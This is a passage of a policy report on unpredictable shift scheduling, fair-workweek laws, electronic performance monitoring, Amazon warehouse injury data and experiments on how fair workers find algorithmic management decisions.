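Schneider and Harknett attribute some of the harm to money problems at home, but much more of it to conflict between work and the rest of life. In one experiment they cite, workers would have taken a 20 per cent pay cut, or €56 a week for Marek, in exchange for more predictable hours. When the Federal Reserve asked people to choose between a stable job and a variable one that paid "a lot more", 40 per cent still chose the stable job.

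Unstable schedules may affect workers' children. *Precarious Work Schedules And Population Health* (Harknett and Schneider, 2020) reports that parents with unstable schedules rely on more complicated and informal child care, and that their young children have more behavioural problems, including acting out and sadness. Denise's childcare clash happened once in a month, but a parent who had one every other week would soon be relying on neighbours.

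These studies do not prove that unpredictable schedules cause the harm. Workers who are angry about their hours may be more likely to click on an advertisement for a survey about work. Bad schedules also tend to come with low pay, high turnover and few prospects, which could do the same harm.

### The Gap experiment

A team led by Joan Williams, Susan Lambert and Saravanan Kesavan ran a randomised trial of new scheduling practices in 28 Gap shops around San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016. The researchers assigned 25 shops at random and kept the other three, which had piloted the practices, in the treatment group, for a total of 19 treatment shops and nine controls.

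Just before the trial, Gap had told all its American shops to publish rotas two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts. The trial therefore tested what could be added to those two rules. Managers in the treatment shops agreed to do the following, as far as business allowed:

- use standard start and end times for shifts;
- give each person roughly the same shifts every week;
- promise a core group of part-timers at least 20 hours a week, though without a firm guarantee;
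- let staff swap shifts through an app without asking a manager;
- add staff at set times, in the 13 shops where sales data suggested that more people would sell more.

Schedules became only a little more stable. In weeks when the new practices applied, 41 per cent of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes away from the published time, compared with 46 per cent in other weeks. A part-timer with 16 shifts a month could expect nearly ten at the same time of day, up from about nine. Most staff got no extra hours, and about half of the part-timers in both groups still wanted more.

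The effect on business was larger. Williams and colleagues estimated that median sales rose by 7 per cent and sales per hour of labour by 5 per cent. Over 35 weeks, this came to about $2.9 million in extra revenue, while Gap spent about $31,200 on the additional staff. The later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), gave a more cautious estimate by comparing all the shops assigned to the new practices with the controls, whether or not their managers carried the practices out. The assigned shops had 3.3 per cent higher sales and used 1.8 per cent less labour.

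Experienced staff were less likely to leave the treatment shops, which probably helped because they knew the stock and the customers. Managers also noticed fewer late arrivals, since people now took the same bus to work each day. Denise's one late arrival, by contrast, followed a change to her start time.

Gap probably gained more than its staff. Staff got steadier weeks, but the shops sold more with slightly fewer paid hours, and there is no sign that workers shared in the extra revenue. Even so, Gap shortened the required notice of schedules from two weeks to ten days when the study ended. The trial covered one chain and tested all five practices together, so it can't show which of them had an effect.

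### Seattle's law

In 2015, San Francisco became the first American city to require advance notice of shifts, and eight other cities and the state of Oregon have followed. Nearly all of these "fair workweek" laws require 14 days' notice and extra pay for late changes. Most cover large shops and restaurants, though Chicago's also covers warehouses.

The most detailed evaluation is of Seattle's law, which took effect in July 2017. The law applies to shops and restaurants with at least 500 employees worldwide, and also requires extra pay for shifts less than ten hours apart. In *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021) surveyed 754 covered workers before the law and two more groups in the two years after it. They compared these workers with several thousand workers at the same companies in 24 metropolitan areas without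 such a law.

The comparison removes changes that would have happened anyway. Late shift changes without extra pay fell by 19 percentage points in Seattle and by 6 points in the other areas, so the estimated effect of the law is a 13-point drop. By the same method, the law raised the share of workers with at least two weeks' notice by an estimated 11 points, the share who slept well by 11 and the share who were happy by 7. It lowered the share with at least one material hardship, such as trouble paying bills or getting enough food, by 10 points.

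These are large effects for a law that employers only partly obeyed. Two years after it took effect, more than 40 per cent of covered workers still got less than two weeks' notice. But Harknett and colleagues had only one round of data from before the law, so they could not check whether Seattle and the other areas had been changing in the same way before then. The effects were also smaller when they compared Seattle with places just outside the city. The researchers suggest that employers there may have copied Seattle's practices, but the effects would also look smaller if workers' lives had been improving across the whole region for other reasons.

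Harknett and colleagues also estimated that if employers eliminated all six kinds of unpredictability in the survey, the share of workers who slept well would rise from 31 to 80 per cent. This is hard to believe. The law reduced the average number of kinds workers faced by 0.5, from about 2.8, so the estimate extrapolates to a change roughly six times as large as the one observed. It also assumes that the law affected sleep only through those six practices.

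The law had no detectable effect on psychological distress, even though distress was strongly linked to schedules in the 2018 study. The improvement in schedules may have been too small to reduce distress. Or much of the distress may come from other features of these jobs, in which case the earlier surveys overstate the mental health benefits of better schedules. The evidence on sleep is stronger, because the Gap trial and an evaluation in Emeryville, a small Californian city, also found improvements.

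### Later evaluations

Schneider and Harknett's review counts nine quantitative studies of these laws, three of them their own. They are therefore not a neutral party, but their review does report the dissenting results. The largest study, Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026), *Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.*, covers 87,123 workers and five laws. It finds that the laws raised the share of workers with two weeks' notice by 13 points, cut clopening by 8 points, and cut changes to the timing of shifts by 7. Cancellations and on-call shifts did not fall significantly. The effects varied widely by place, which Schneider and colleagues connect with how well each place enforces its law.

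Kwon and Raman's study of payroll records at three large retail chains found less benefit from advance notice. Notice increased by 35 per cent in Chicago and by 6 per cent in Los Angeles and Philadelphia, but people's working days and start times were no more consistent from week to week than before. Two weeks' notice of an irregular schedule gives a worker time to arrange child care, but it doesn't add hours to Marek's thin second week.

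The main objection to these laws is that employers will offer fewer hours to avoid having to cancel any. Yelowitz, using a general government survey, found that four of the laws increased part-time work by 9 percentage points, mostly among people who wanted full-time jobs. However, the survey does not identify which employers the laws cover, and Yelowitz had to assume that people work in the city where they live. Studies with better information about employers, including Kwon and Raman's, find no significant change in total hours. *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes* (Pickens and Sojourner, 2025) finds no effect on employment in New York's fast-food restaurants, possibly in part because restaurants ignored the law.

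Some workers may also lose out even when the average does not change. In Oregon, Gruber found no overall change in employment or hours, but some estimates show small gains for men and losses for women in grocery and food service. Managers may assume that men can more easily work whatever a fixed rota requires. If so, a rule meant to help people with caring duties would leave some of them with less work. Kwon and Raman also found 12 per cent less new hiring in Philadelphia, which may suit existing staff who want more shifts but not people looking for a job.

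Under Chicago's law, an employer owes one hour's extra pay for each shift whose timing it changes late. If Denise's three changes all counted, she would receive €42, against the €448 she lost. The payment does more to discourage late changes than to compensate workers. Managers can also persuade staff to agree to a change. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers' and managers' experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement*, many managers described enticing workers to accept their requests while regarding the agreement as completely voluntary.

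In Europe, Denise would have less specific protection. Helme (2025) argues in *The 'Humanisation of Work' Principle*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, that EU law does little to regulate schedules set by algorithms. The exception Helme identifies is a neglected article of the Working Time Directive that requires employers to adapt work to the worker. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet interpreted the article.

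### Software and staffing policy

Software causes only some of this instability, and at Gap it may have caused less than half. Changes in customer numbers explained only 30 per cent of the week-to-week variation in the shops' payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters. One shop expected a delivery of 250 boxes and got 11. Another had four changes to its promotions in one week. Visits by senior executives also upset the rota, and one manager had to add 100 to 150 hours of work at four days' notice. Another used 70 hours to prepare for a visit that never happened.

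The labour budget did more harm. Headquarters gave each shop a fixed number of hours, and a manager who exceeded it could expect an email to the whole district with the shop's name in red. A manager scheduling by hand would have faced the same limit. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Vision 2020* (2020) recommends policies to change how frontline managers behave, because those managers set the schedules. The Gap evidence suggests that many of them can change little unless somebody above them changes the budget or the delivery plan.

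But the software made some things worse. It treated assistants as interchangeable, so managers had to correct rotas that put the wrong skills on the shop floor, and it didn't let managers copy a good week into the next one. Williams and colleagues also argue that scheduling algorithms leave out the costs of instability, such as lost customers and staff who quit, because payroll is easy to count and those costs are not. Software can recalculate the staff needed for every part of the day each time the weather forecast changes, which nobody could do with a paper rota. Harknett and colleagues say such algorithms have made precarious scheduling easier, but none of these studies compares software rotas with handwritten ones, so how much easier is unknown.

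Managers at Gap often overrode the software. At another retailer, they edited 70 per cent of schedules. Vendors call this "emotional scheduling", and headquarters at first discouraged it. During the trial, managers in the treatment shops overrode part or all of the computer's schedule more often than not, and their rotas became steadier and quicker to write. The time one manager of a medium-sized shop spent on a schedule fell from three or four hours to an hour and a half.

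Human review of a rota can therefore help workers, at least when the company wants stable schedules. Before the trial at Gap, the same managers checked the software's output every week, but hours were still unstable because the managers had to meet the same budget that the software was built to meet. A law that required only a human check would not have made schedules at Gap more stable.

The software also brought benefits. In the treatment shops, 62 per cent of part-timers used the swapping app to give up or pick up a shift. Colleagues took 72 per cent of the shifts offered at least a week ahead, but only 30 per cent of those offered less than a day ahead. Three-quarters of staff in these shops said they had a say in which days they worked, compared with two-thirds in the control shops. In weeks when people used the app, they worked about an hour less than the rota had given them. Presumably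 many of them wanted the time off more than the pay, though a worker who gives up a shift because she can't find child care has not really chosen to earn less.

Gap ended on-call shifts almost at once by changing its scheduling system so that managers could not enter them. The two-week notice rule depended on managers meeting a deadline and took longer to settle in, and three shops that kept losing their managers hardly complied at all. Scheduling software could also help regulators. It can store the date of every schedule and every later change, so an inspector in Seattle could check from those records which employers give two weeks' notice, instead of waiting for a worker to complain.

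## Monitoring experiments and warehouse injury records

Psychologists have run experiments on electronic performance monitoring since the 1980s. Because the researcher chooses who is monitored, an experiment can show whether monitoring causes a change, which Eurofound's survey could not. But most are short, and nobody gets hurt in them. The best evidence on injuries comes from records that American employers must keep, and much of the debate over those records concerns Amazon's warehouses.

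### Average effects of monitoring

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 63 studies, most of them American. Some compared people who worked with and without electronic monitoring, and others asked workers how much monitoring they were under. The meta-analysis converts the studies' results to correlations and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

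| Outcome | Groups studied | People | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | –0.10 | –0.16 to –0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | –0.01 | –0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Counterproductive behaviour includes wasting the employer's resources, browsing the web on working time and humiliating colleagues.

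Among 200 workers, half of them monitored, the more stressed 100 would include 50 monitored workers if monitoring had no link with stress. With a correlation of 0.11, they would include 55 or 56, which is a small difference. Siegel and colleagues argue that it matters because many people work under monitoring for hours a day over many years. They may be right, but people might get used to monitoring, and there are too few long-term studies to tell.

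On average, monitored people performed no better than others, although employers usually justify monitoring as a way to maintain performance. Siegel and colleagues suggest that workers concentrate on what the software counts and neglect the rest, and that some see monitoring as a sign of distrust and respond by doing less for the firm.

Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true effect of monitoring varies widely between settings, and for stress the spread is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, monitoring would go with less stress in about a quarter of settings, and the correlation between monitoring and stress would be nearly 0.3 or higher in about one in six.

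Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) reached similar conclusions in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*. The journal version, published in 2023, covers 94 groups and more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found more stress under every kind of monitoring. König's later literature review, *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024), also describes the overall effect on performance as neutral and the link with strain as small. König suggests that opposite effects may cancel out, for example if monitoring makes one worker concentrate and another resentful. The three reviews draw on many of the same studies, and König also worked on the first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

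### Laboratories and real workplaces

Siegel and colleagues found no correlation between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies, but a correlation of 0.16 in field studies. They conclude that laboratories probably understate the effect, because students have no job or wage at stake. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they folded paper aeroplanes.

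The other possibility is that field studies overstate the effect of monitoring on stress. Only three were experiments. Nearly all the rest compared people who already worked under different amounts of monitoring, often in call centres, so the kind of job could explain some of the link, as it could in the European surveys. The studies that are good at establishing causes are too short and artificial to produce lasting strain, so the evidence that monitoring causes stress is weaker than the average of 0.11 suggests.

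The same problem affects the most striking result about the design of monitoring. When the system showed people how they were doing, as the screens at Amazon's stations do, monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress. Without such feedback there was no link. In the example of 200 workers, a correlation of 0.27 would put 63 or 64 of the monitored workers in the more stressed half. But all 11 groups without feedback came from laboratories, and three of the four groups with it came from real workplaces. The comparison may therefore mostly reflect the difference between laboratory and field.

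Performance targets also seem to make monitoring less pleasant. The correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was –0.25 where people had a target and –0.08 where they did not. Only two groups, totalling 120 people, had targets, so this is weak evidence at most. Targets made no difference to the results for performance.

The experiments suggest that workers' responses to monitoring depend on who sees the data. *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), a report by the German university FAU on its own research, describes a study in which 886 people read about imagined workplaces. Participants felt a greater invasion of privacy, were more anxious about evaluation and were less willing to accept the system when managers had access to the data. In a field experiment, a service organisation let employees see daily figures on their own use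 of time that only supervisors had seen before. Unproductive time fell by 11 per cent, though employees put much of the time saved into whatever other activity was most convenient, and not strictly into work that earned revenue.

Ravid and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively. It is less clear that openness protects workers from stress. Siegel, König and Jörg (2025), in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, surveyed 365 blue-collar workers at 29 organisations in Germany, where works councils have a legal say over new monitoring systems. Workers under more monitoring reported more stress. The link was about as strong among workers who thought the monitoring was meant to help them, whose team leader consulted them, or who thought the works council had influence as it was among other workers. The sample is modest and the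 workers were volunteers, so the study could have missed a small protective effect.

### Software and people as supervisors

Several experiments have compared monitoring by software with monitoring by a person. In one, reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024), 157 students met in groups on Zoom to think up themes for an amusement park. A research assistant monitored some groups, while others saw an account in the meeting named "AI Technology Feed", which the researchers controlled. After three minutes, every group got a message that it was not producing enough ideas.

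The students then worked alone for five minutes. Those who thought AI was monitoring them came up with 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for the others, and 31 per cent criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 per cent. The assistant had delivered the message in person, though, while the AI account had sent it in writing. Schlund and Zitek ran the experiment again with 117 people, this time using identical written messages and changing only the sender's name. The gap shrank, but the AI group still had fewer ideas, averaging 6.2 compared with 7.7.

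In their last experiment, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales, with either software or a person analysing their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, people expected less autonomy under software (2.5 on a seven-point scale) than under a person (2.9). When the purpose was to help them improve, the scores were 3.2 under software and 3.0 under a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling people that the software would help them improve, rather than evaluate them, raised expected autonomy about twice as much as replacing the evaluating software with a person.

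The participants could not check whether the stated purpose was true. An employer can say a tool is for training and later use its scores in a disciplinary meeting. The German blue-collar workers, who were judging real employers, were no less stressed by monitoring they thought was supportive.

Other experiments give a different picture of the human supervisor. In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) paid 244 people, nearly all students, to move sliders on a screen to an exact midpoint. In each round, either another participant acting as the boss or an algorithm decided whether to impose a minimum output, below which workers earned nothing for that round. Output rose when a person imposed the minimum but not when the algorithm did. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the algorithm simply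 chose at random with even odds, so this is weak evidence that people ignore software. Raising the minimum from 4 sliders to 26 had no clear effect on output.

*The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) tested something closer to Denise's pick-rate target. Each of 254 people received 120 points and chose how many to give up, which stood in for effort. Their manager earned two points for each point given up. The worker got a bonus for reaching a threshold, which the manager set either after seeing the worker's choice or in advance, as software would require. People gave up about 11 fewer points when the manager set the threshold in advance. They wrongly expected a lower threshold in that case, but thought both methods were about equally fair.

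A person set the threshold both times, so Strobel's experiment tests fixed rules and provides little evidence about surveillance. But a fixed rule was part of Denise's problem. A supervisor who looked at her rate of 91 items an hour could have allowed for the bulky goods, which was impossible with a target of 100 set beforehand.

Workers may also tolerate more from software than from a human manager. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 382 people worked under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture of the two. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40 per cent, yet workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a weaker emotional reaction to AI evaluation. If they are right, an employer or inspector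 who waits for complaints may miss some of the harm.

### Monitoring for safety or training

Monitoring works better when it targets one behaviour that everyone agrees is important. Siegel and colleagues left out studies of hand-washing in hospitals because washing hands is a single, well-defined act, unlike most jobs. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) followed 71 hospital units where electronic badges recorded whether staff washed their hands. Compliance rose sharply but began to slip after a couple of years. When the monitoring stopped, compliance fell below its original level, perhaps because staff had come to rely on the system for a habit they used to keep up themselves.

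Road transport provides similar evidence. Hickman and Hanowski (2011) studied two American haulage companies that installed cameras to save footage of sudden braking or swerving, which managers used to coach drivers. Risky incidents fell by 37 per cent at one company and 52 per cent at the other, compared with the weeks before the coaching began. In a later study by the American workplace-safety institute NIOSH, warning lights in the cab made little difference alone, but lights combined with coaching from a supervisor reduced risky driving. Coaching seems to account for most of the improvement, and it requires records that identify individual drivers.

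These results give some support to the European Commission's draft exclusion for systems used only for safety. They also show that the exclusion should be narrow, because a camera that saves the seconds around a near miss is quite different from a system that also logs idling and fuel use, as many American truckers' systems do.

Removing a control can also help. A large German bakery chain asked its workers and managers which checklists took the most time for the least value, then dropped two of the worst in a random half of its shops. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025) found in *Is This Really Kneaded?* that sales rose in those shops. A checklist that no one finds useful, whether paper or digital, can hurt the employer as well as the workers.

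### Twelve seconds an item

Whether a worker looks slow after leaving her station depends partly on the period over which her employer calculates her rate. If the target is 300 items an hour, a five-minute absence means she misses 25 items. To make them up within the hour, she would have to pick an item every 11 seconds instead of every 12. If she keeps to her usual speed, she ends the hour on 275 items, or 92 per cent of the target. Over four hours, the same absence leaves her on 1,175 out of 1,200, or 98 per cent.

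Idle-time measures, such as Amazon's time off task, can count an absence that has already lowered a worker's output. Suppose the software counts any gap of more than five minutes between scans. A worker who is away for four and a half minutes misses 22 items but has no idle time. A worker who takes three six-minute trips to the toilet has 18 minutes of idle time if the software counts each whole gap, but three minutes if it counts only the excess. An employer with a limit of 15 minutes a shift would warn this worker under the first method but not under the second. France's data-protection regulator has fined Amazon partly over idle-time indicators.

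Workers can be penalized for small differences in speed. Denise's target allowed 36 seconds an item, and she lost ten points that week for taking just under 40, a rate of 91 items an hour.

### Injury rates at Amazon and elsewhere

American employers must record work injuries that need more than first aid, or that lead to days off, lighter duties or a transfer to another job. Larger warehouses send yearly totals to the federal safety regulator, OSHA. The standard rate is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers a year, calculated by multiplying cases by 200,000 and dividing by total hours worked. A warehouse with 52 injuries in 1.6 million hours has a rate of 6.5.

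The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions, calculated from these filings that Amazon's warehouses had 6.6 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2022, compared with 3.2 at other companies' warehouses. It counted an injury as serious if the worker needed time off or lighter duties. Amazon employed 36 per cent of the country's warehouse workers and had 53 per cent of the serious injuries. The unions want to organise Amazon, so they are not neutral, but the underlying data come from the employers' own reports.

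In December 2024 the staff of the Senate's labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* after an 18-month investigation. It reports that Amazon recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that in each of seven years its workers were nearly twice as likely to get hurt as workers at other companies' warehouses. The first gap is smaller because the industry average includes Amazon. The same effect appears in the unions' 2022 figures, where the average injury rate for all warehouses works out at 4.4. Amazon's rate of 6.6 is about 50 per cent above that average, but more than double the rate at other companies' warehouses.

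Amazon said the Senate report was factually wrong and relied on selective, outdated information. The company prefers to compare its injury rate with that of other very large warehouse employers, where it looks ordinary. This is fair in principle, since small storage depots do different work, but Amazon employs so many of the workers in that group that its own rate largely determines the group's average.

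Amazon also says that its rate of recordable injuries in the United States fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023, and its rate of injuries leading to time off by 75 per cent. The committee objects that 2019 was an unusually bad year and that the rate hardly changed after 2020. But 2020 was unusual too, because Amazon stopped disciplining people over their speed for part of it, so each side's starting year favours its own argument. The larger fall in injuries leading to time off may partly reflect a policy of moving injured workers to lighter duties, which can be good for them but doesn't mean that fewer people got hurt.

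### Pace, hazards, staffing and reporting

A high injury rate could come from the speed of the work, the physical task, who is doing it and for how long, or how carefully the employer keeps records. Oversight of software would mainly help with the speed of the work.

The most direct evidence on speed comes from inside Amazon. According to the Senate committee, an internal team on Project Soteria found in 2020 that faster work was associated with more injuries. The team studied two temporary policies from the start of the pandemic, a pause in discipline over speed and more generous time off, and recommended keeping both, but Amazon did not. The company says a second team reviewed the work and found the method invalid. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the data, and so much else changed in warehouses in spring 2020 that even a careful analysis would struggle to isolate the effect of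 one policy.

A second project, Elderwand, estimated in 2021 that pickers at robotic warehouses faced a greater risk of back injury beyond about 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift. With an hour of breaks, that limit averages about 216 picks an hour, and a picker working at 300 an hour would pass it after about six and a half hours. The committee says that Amazon considered ways of keeping people under the limit but did not adopt them. California's quota law sets no maximum rate, so it would not have required Amazon to do so.

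The effects of speed and of the physical task are hard to separate, because equipment usually changes both. Burtch, Greenwood and Watson compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots that bring the shelves to the pickers. Severe injuries were about 40 per cent less common in the robotic warehouses, and minor injuries about 77 per cent more common. The robots eliminate the long walks, and presumably some of the accidents that happen on them, but pickers then stand in one place and repeat the same reach several times as often. An overall injury rate would not show most of this difference, because it counts a sprained wrist and a crushed foot as one case each.

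New workers get hurt more often, so staffing affects injury rates. When Amazon's rate rose in 2021, the company pointed to the large number of people it had hired and trained during the pandemic. That probably explains part of the rise. However, The New York Times reported that year that Amazon was losing the equivalent of its whole hourly workforce about every eight months. If the pace of work drives people out, it also indirectly causes some of the injuries among their replacements. Busy periods combine faster work, longer hours and more temporary staff. The committee found that recordable injuries ran at a rate of more than 10 per 100 workers in the week of Amazon's 2019 Prime Day sale.

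The injury rate for the same week rises to almost 45 when it includes injuries that Amazon did not have to report. Most of these were presumably minor, but employers have a reason to treat injuries with ice and rest at on-site clinics, because injuries treated that way stay out of the official count. Amazon has argued that it looks worse than its rivals because it records injuries more scrupulously. This could explain some of the gap with other companies, though probably not a doubling of serious injuries, which are harder to overlook.

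Surveying workers directly avoids relying on the employer's records. Gutelius and Pinto, at the University of Illinois Chicago, surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in 42 states for *Pain Points* (2023). About 41 per cent said they had been hurt on the job at Amazon, and 69 per cent had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. At a rate of 6.5 recordable injuries per 100 workers a year, about 18 per cent of workers would have been hurt after three years. Much of the difference must come from injuries that employers are not required to record.

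Amazon dismissed the survey, saying that the groups behind it had an ulterior motive and had found respondents on social media. Recruiting this way is a weakness, as it is in the Shift Project's surveys of shop workers. However, the survey covered only current employees, so it missed anyone who had lost or left their job because of an injury.

This evidence makes it likely that speed causes some of the injuries at Amazon, but nobody knows what share. It is even weaker on the role of software, because a supervisor could set the same rate without it. A proper test would randomly vary the rate, or the discipline attached to it, across similar warehouses for several months. Amazon could run such an experiment, as Gap did with its rotas.

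### What occupational-health reviews add

Evidence from other employers deals more with stress than with physical injury. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026), an editorial in a journal of occupational health, draws on a review of 39 studies from 2022 to 2024. Its firmest finding is that algorithmic management puts platform workers under time pressure, which is associated with more stress. Studies of ordinary workplaces suggest similar effects, including heavier workloads, less autonomy and less time to talk to colleagues.

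The largest survey in the review covered 27,250 workers across the EU. Each additional point on its scale of algorithmic management was associated with 21 per cent more psychosocial risks, such as time pressure and isolation, and 16.5 per cent more health problems. Like the other European surveys, it cannot show whether the algorithmic management or the problems came first.

Bowdler and colleagues consider the evidence for benefits limited and largely theoretical. The usual example is flexible hours, which often come with new forms of control. The editorial recommends involving workers in designing these systems as the most promising protection. In the German survey, consultation made no measurable difference to stress, but this may not contradict the recommendation, since having an approachable team leader is different from having a say over the target.

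Bowdler and colleagues also want risk assessments to cover algorithmic management whether or not it uses AI, so the assessments would include Denise's fixed target and point score. They acknowledge that researchers have no standard measure of how intensively a firm uses such systems, especially outside platform work, and that there are too few long-term studies. A back injury from repetitive work can take years to develop, and by then the worker may have changed jobs, so the injury may appear in another employer's records or in none.

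## Experiments on fair procedure and algorithmic managers

Researchers can find out within minutes whether people think a decision is fair, whereas a back injury can take years to appear. Psychologists have studied fairness in human decisions since the 1970s and in algorithmic decisions for about the past decade. Several of the newer experiments are directly relevant to the legal distinction because they compare software that assigns or schedules work with software that judges the people doing it.

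### Why procedure matters

Procedural justice is how fair people think the method behind a decision is, apart from whether they like the result. The idea comes from research on courtrooms. *Procedural Justice* (1975), by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, distinguished process control, which is a say over the evidence and arguments that reach the decision-maker, from decision control, which is a say over the outcome. Thibaut and Walker compared trials in which each side presents its own case with trials in which the judge also runs the investigation. Most people, including people who lost, thought the first kind was fairer. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people will leave a decision to somebody else if they can present their own case.

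Gerald Leventhal's six criteria, published in 1980, are easier to apply to a workplace. The table applies them to the pick-rate target in Denise's warehouse, assuming the firm set it without asking the pickers and has no procedure for changing it.

| Criterion | Meaning | Target of 100 items an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same rules for everyone, every time | Met |
| Lack of bias | No self-interest or prejudice in the decision | Met between one picker and another, though the firm gains from a higher figure |
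| Accuracy | Good information behind the decision | Not met, because it ignores bulky goods |
| Correctability | A way to change a wrong decision | Not met |
| Representation | Attention to the concerns of the people affected | Not met |
| Ethicality | Compatibility with basic moral standards | Depends on whether the pace injures people |

A fixed rule is almost automatically consistent. It does worse on accuracy, correctability and representation, which usually require someone to listen to workers and add what the rule leaves out. The criteria apply equally to a decision about one person and a rule that covers 80 people.

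Thibaut and Walker assumed that people want to be heard because it improves their chances of a good outcome. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) that people also value a hearing because it shows that others respect them as members of the group. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in 1990 with students who had to meet a goal on a task. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the goal, some could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and the rest could not comment at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards still thought it fairer than did those who could not comment.

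The students' goal was more like a pick-rate target than a dismissal, so the experiment suggests that a hearing also matters for process-level uses. But an empty hearing can backfire. Robert Folger and colleagues found in 1979 that a chance to speak could leave people less satisfied if they learned that others also thought the outcome was unfair.

Workers who consider procedures fair tend to have better attitudes to work. Jason Colquitt and colleagues pooled 183 studies in *Justice at the Millennium* (2001). After they corrected for measurement error, procedural justice correlated at 0.62 with job satisfaction, 0.57 with commitment to the organisation and 0.36 with performance. These correlations are much stronger than the 0.11 between monitoring and stress, partly because many justice studies measure fairness and satisfaction in the same questionnaire, and people who like their jobs tend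 to rate both highly.

Some evidence also links unfair treatment at work to poor health. Robbins, Ford and Tetrick pooled 83 studies in *Perceived Unfairness and Employee Health* (2012) and found that people who felt unfairly treated had poorer mental and physical health. Mika Kivimäki and colleagues followed 6,442 male British civil servants who had no heart disease at the start, and reported in 2005 that those who had described a high level of justice at work were about a third less likely to develop it. The men answered before they fell ill, which makes this better evidence than a single survey. But the questions were mostly about line managers, such as whether they listened or criticised people unfairly, so the result may not apply to algorithms.

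### Assigning work and judging people

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, came closest to testing the legal distinction. In September 2016 Lee paid 228 Americans on Mechanical Turk to each read about one management decision, described as made by either a manager or an algorithm, and rate its fairness from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

| Decision | Manager | Algorithm | Difference |
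|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning a factory worker a maintenance task | 6.21 | 5.90 | 0.31 |
| Calling in a barista with a few hours' notice | 3.96 | 3.61 | 0.35 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 | 1.58 |
| Evaluating a call-centre worker's calls | 6.11 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

Lee describes hiring and evaluation as needing human skills, such as intuition, and the other two decisions as needing mechanical ones. People thought algorithms were much less fair than human managers at hiring and evaluation. For the mechanical decisions, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Lee had expected people to prefer algorithms for hiring and evaluation, because software has no favourites. Instead, many participants thought software couldn't judge a person properly, and some found being judged by it demeaning.

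These results support stricter rules for decisions about people, but they don't show that people are content with scheduling software. The algorithm that called in the barista scored 3.61, hardly better than the 3.39 for the algorithm that evaluated calls. The two cases differ mainly in how people rated the human manager. They trusted a manager to evaluate staff, but thought it unfair for either a manager or an algorithm to call someone in at a few hours' notice.

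That supports Seattle's approach of regulating the notice itself. A few participants did object to the software specifically. One pointed out that the algorithm wouldn't account for how far the barista had to travel or what plans he had made, but Denise's rota had the same problem.

The four stories differ in more than the skills involved. The barista gets bad news, while the applicant and the call-centre worker never learn their results. Fewer than 30 people read each version of Lee's stories, so the true difference for scheduling could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 points in the algorithm's favour to 1.3 points against it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people find the two kinds of scheduling equally fair.

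*The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions* (Nagtegaal, 2021) reports a similar split in two survey experiments with 109 Dutch public employees. The employees thought automated decisions were more just for simple management practices and human decisions more just for complex ones. This doesn't exactly match the legal distinction, because a decision about one person, such as whether a travel claim meets the rules, can be very simple. A rota is complex unless the employer ignores most of what matters to the people on it, such as child care, bus times and second jobs.

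### Being reduced to a number

In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) report five studies on why people object to algorithms in personnel decisions. They argue that people object because they feel reduced to numbers. People expect an algorithm to leave out qualities that are hard to measure, and to misjudge the facts it does use because it can't account for their context.

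In the first study, 199 people read that a company had promoted or laid off half its workforce. The average fairness rating was 4.92 out of 7 when managers had chosen the workers and 4.21 when an algorithm had. Participants thought the algorithm had used more factors than the managers, about 7.5 compared with 6. They also thought it had given less weight to qualities such as leadership and potential, and this second belief was associated with the lower fairness ratings.

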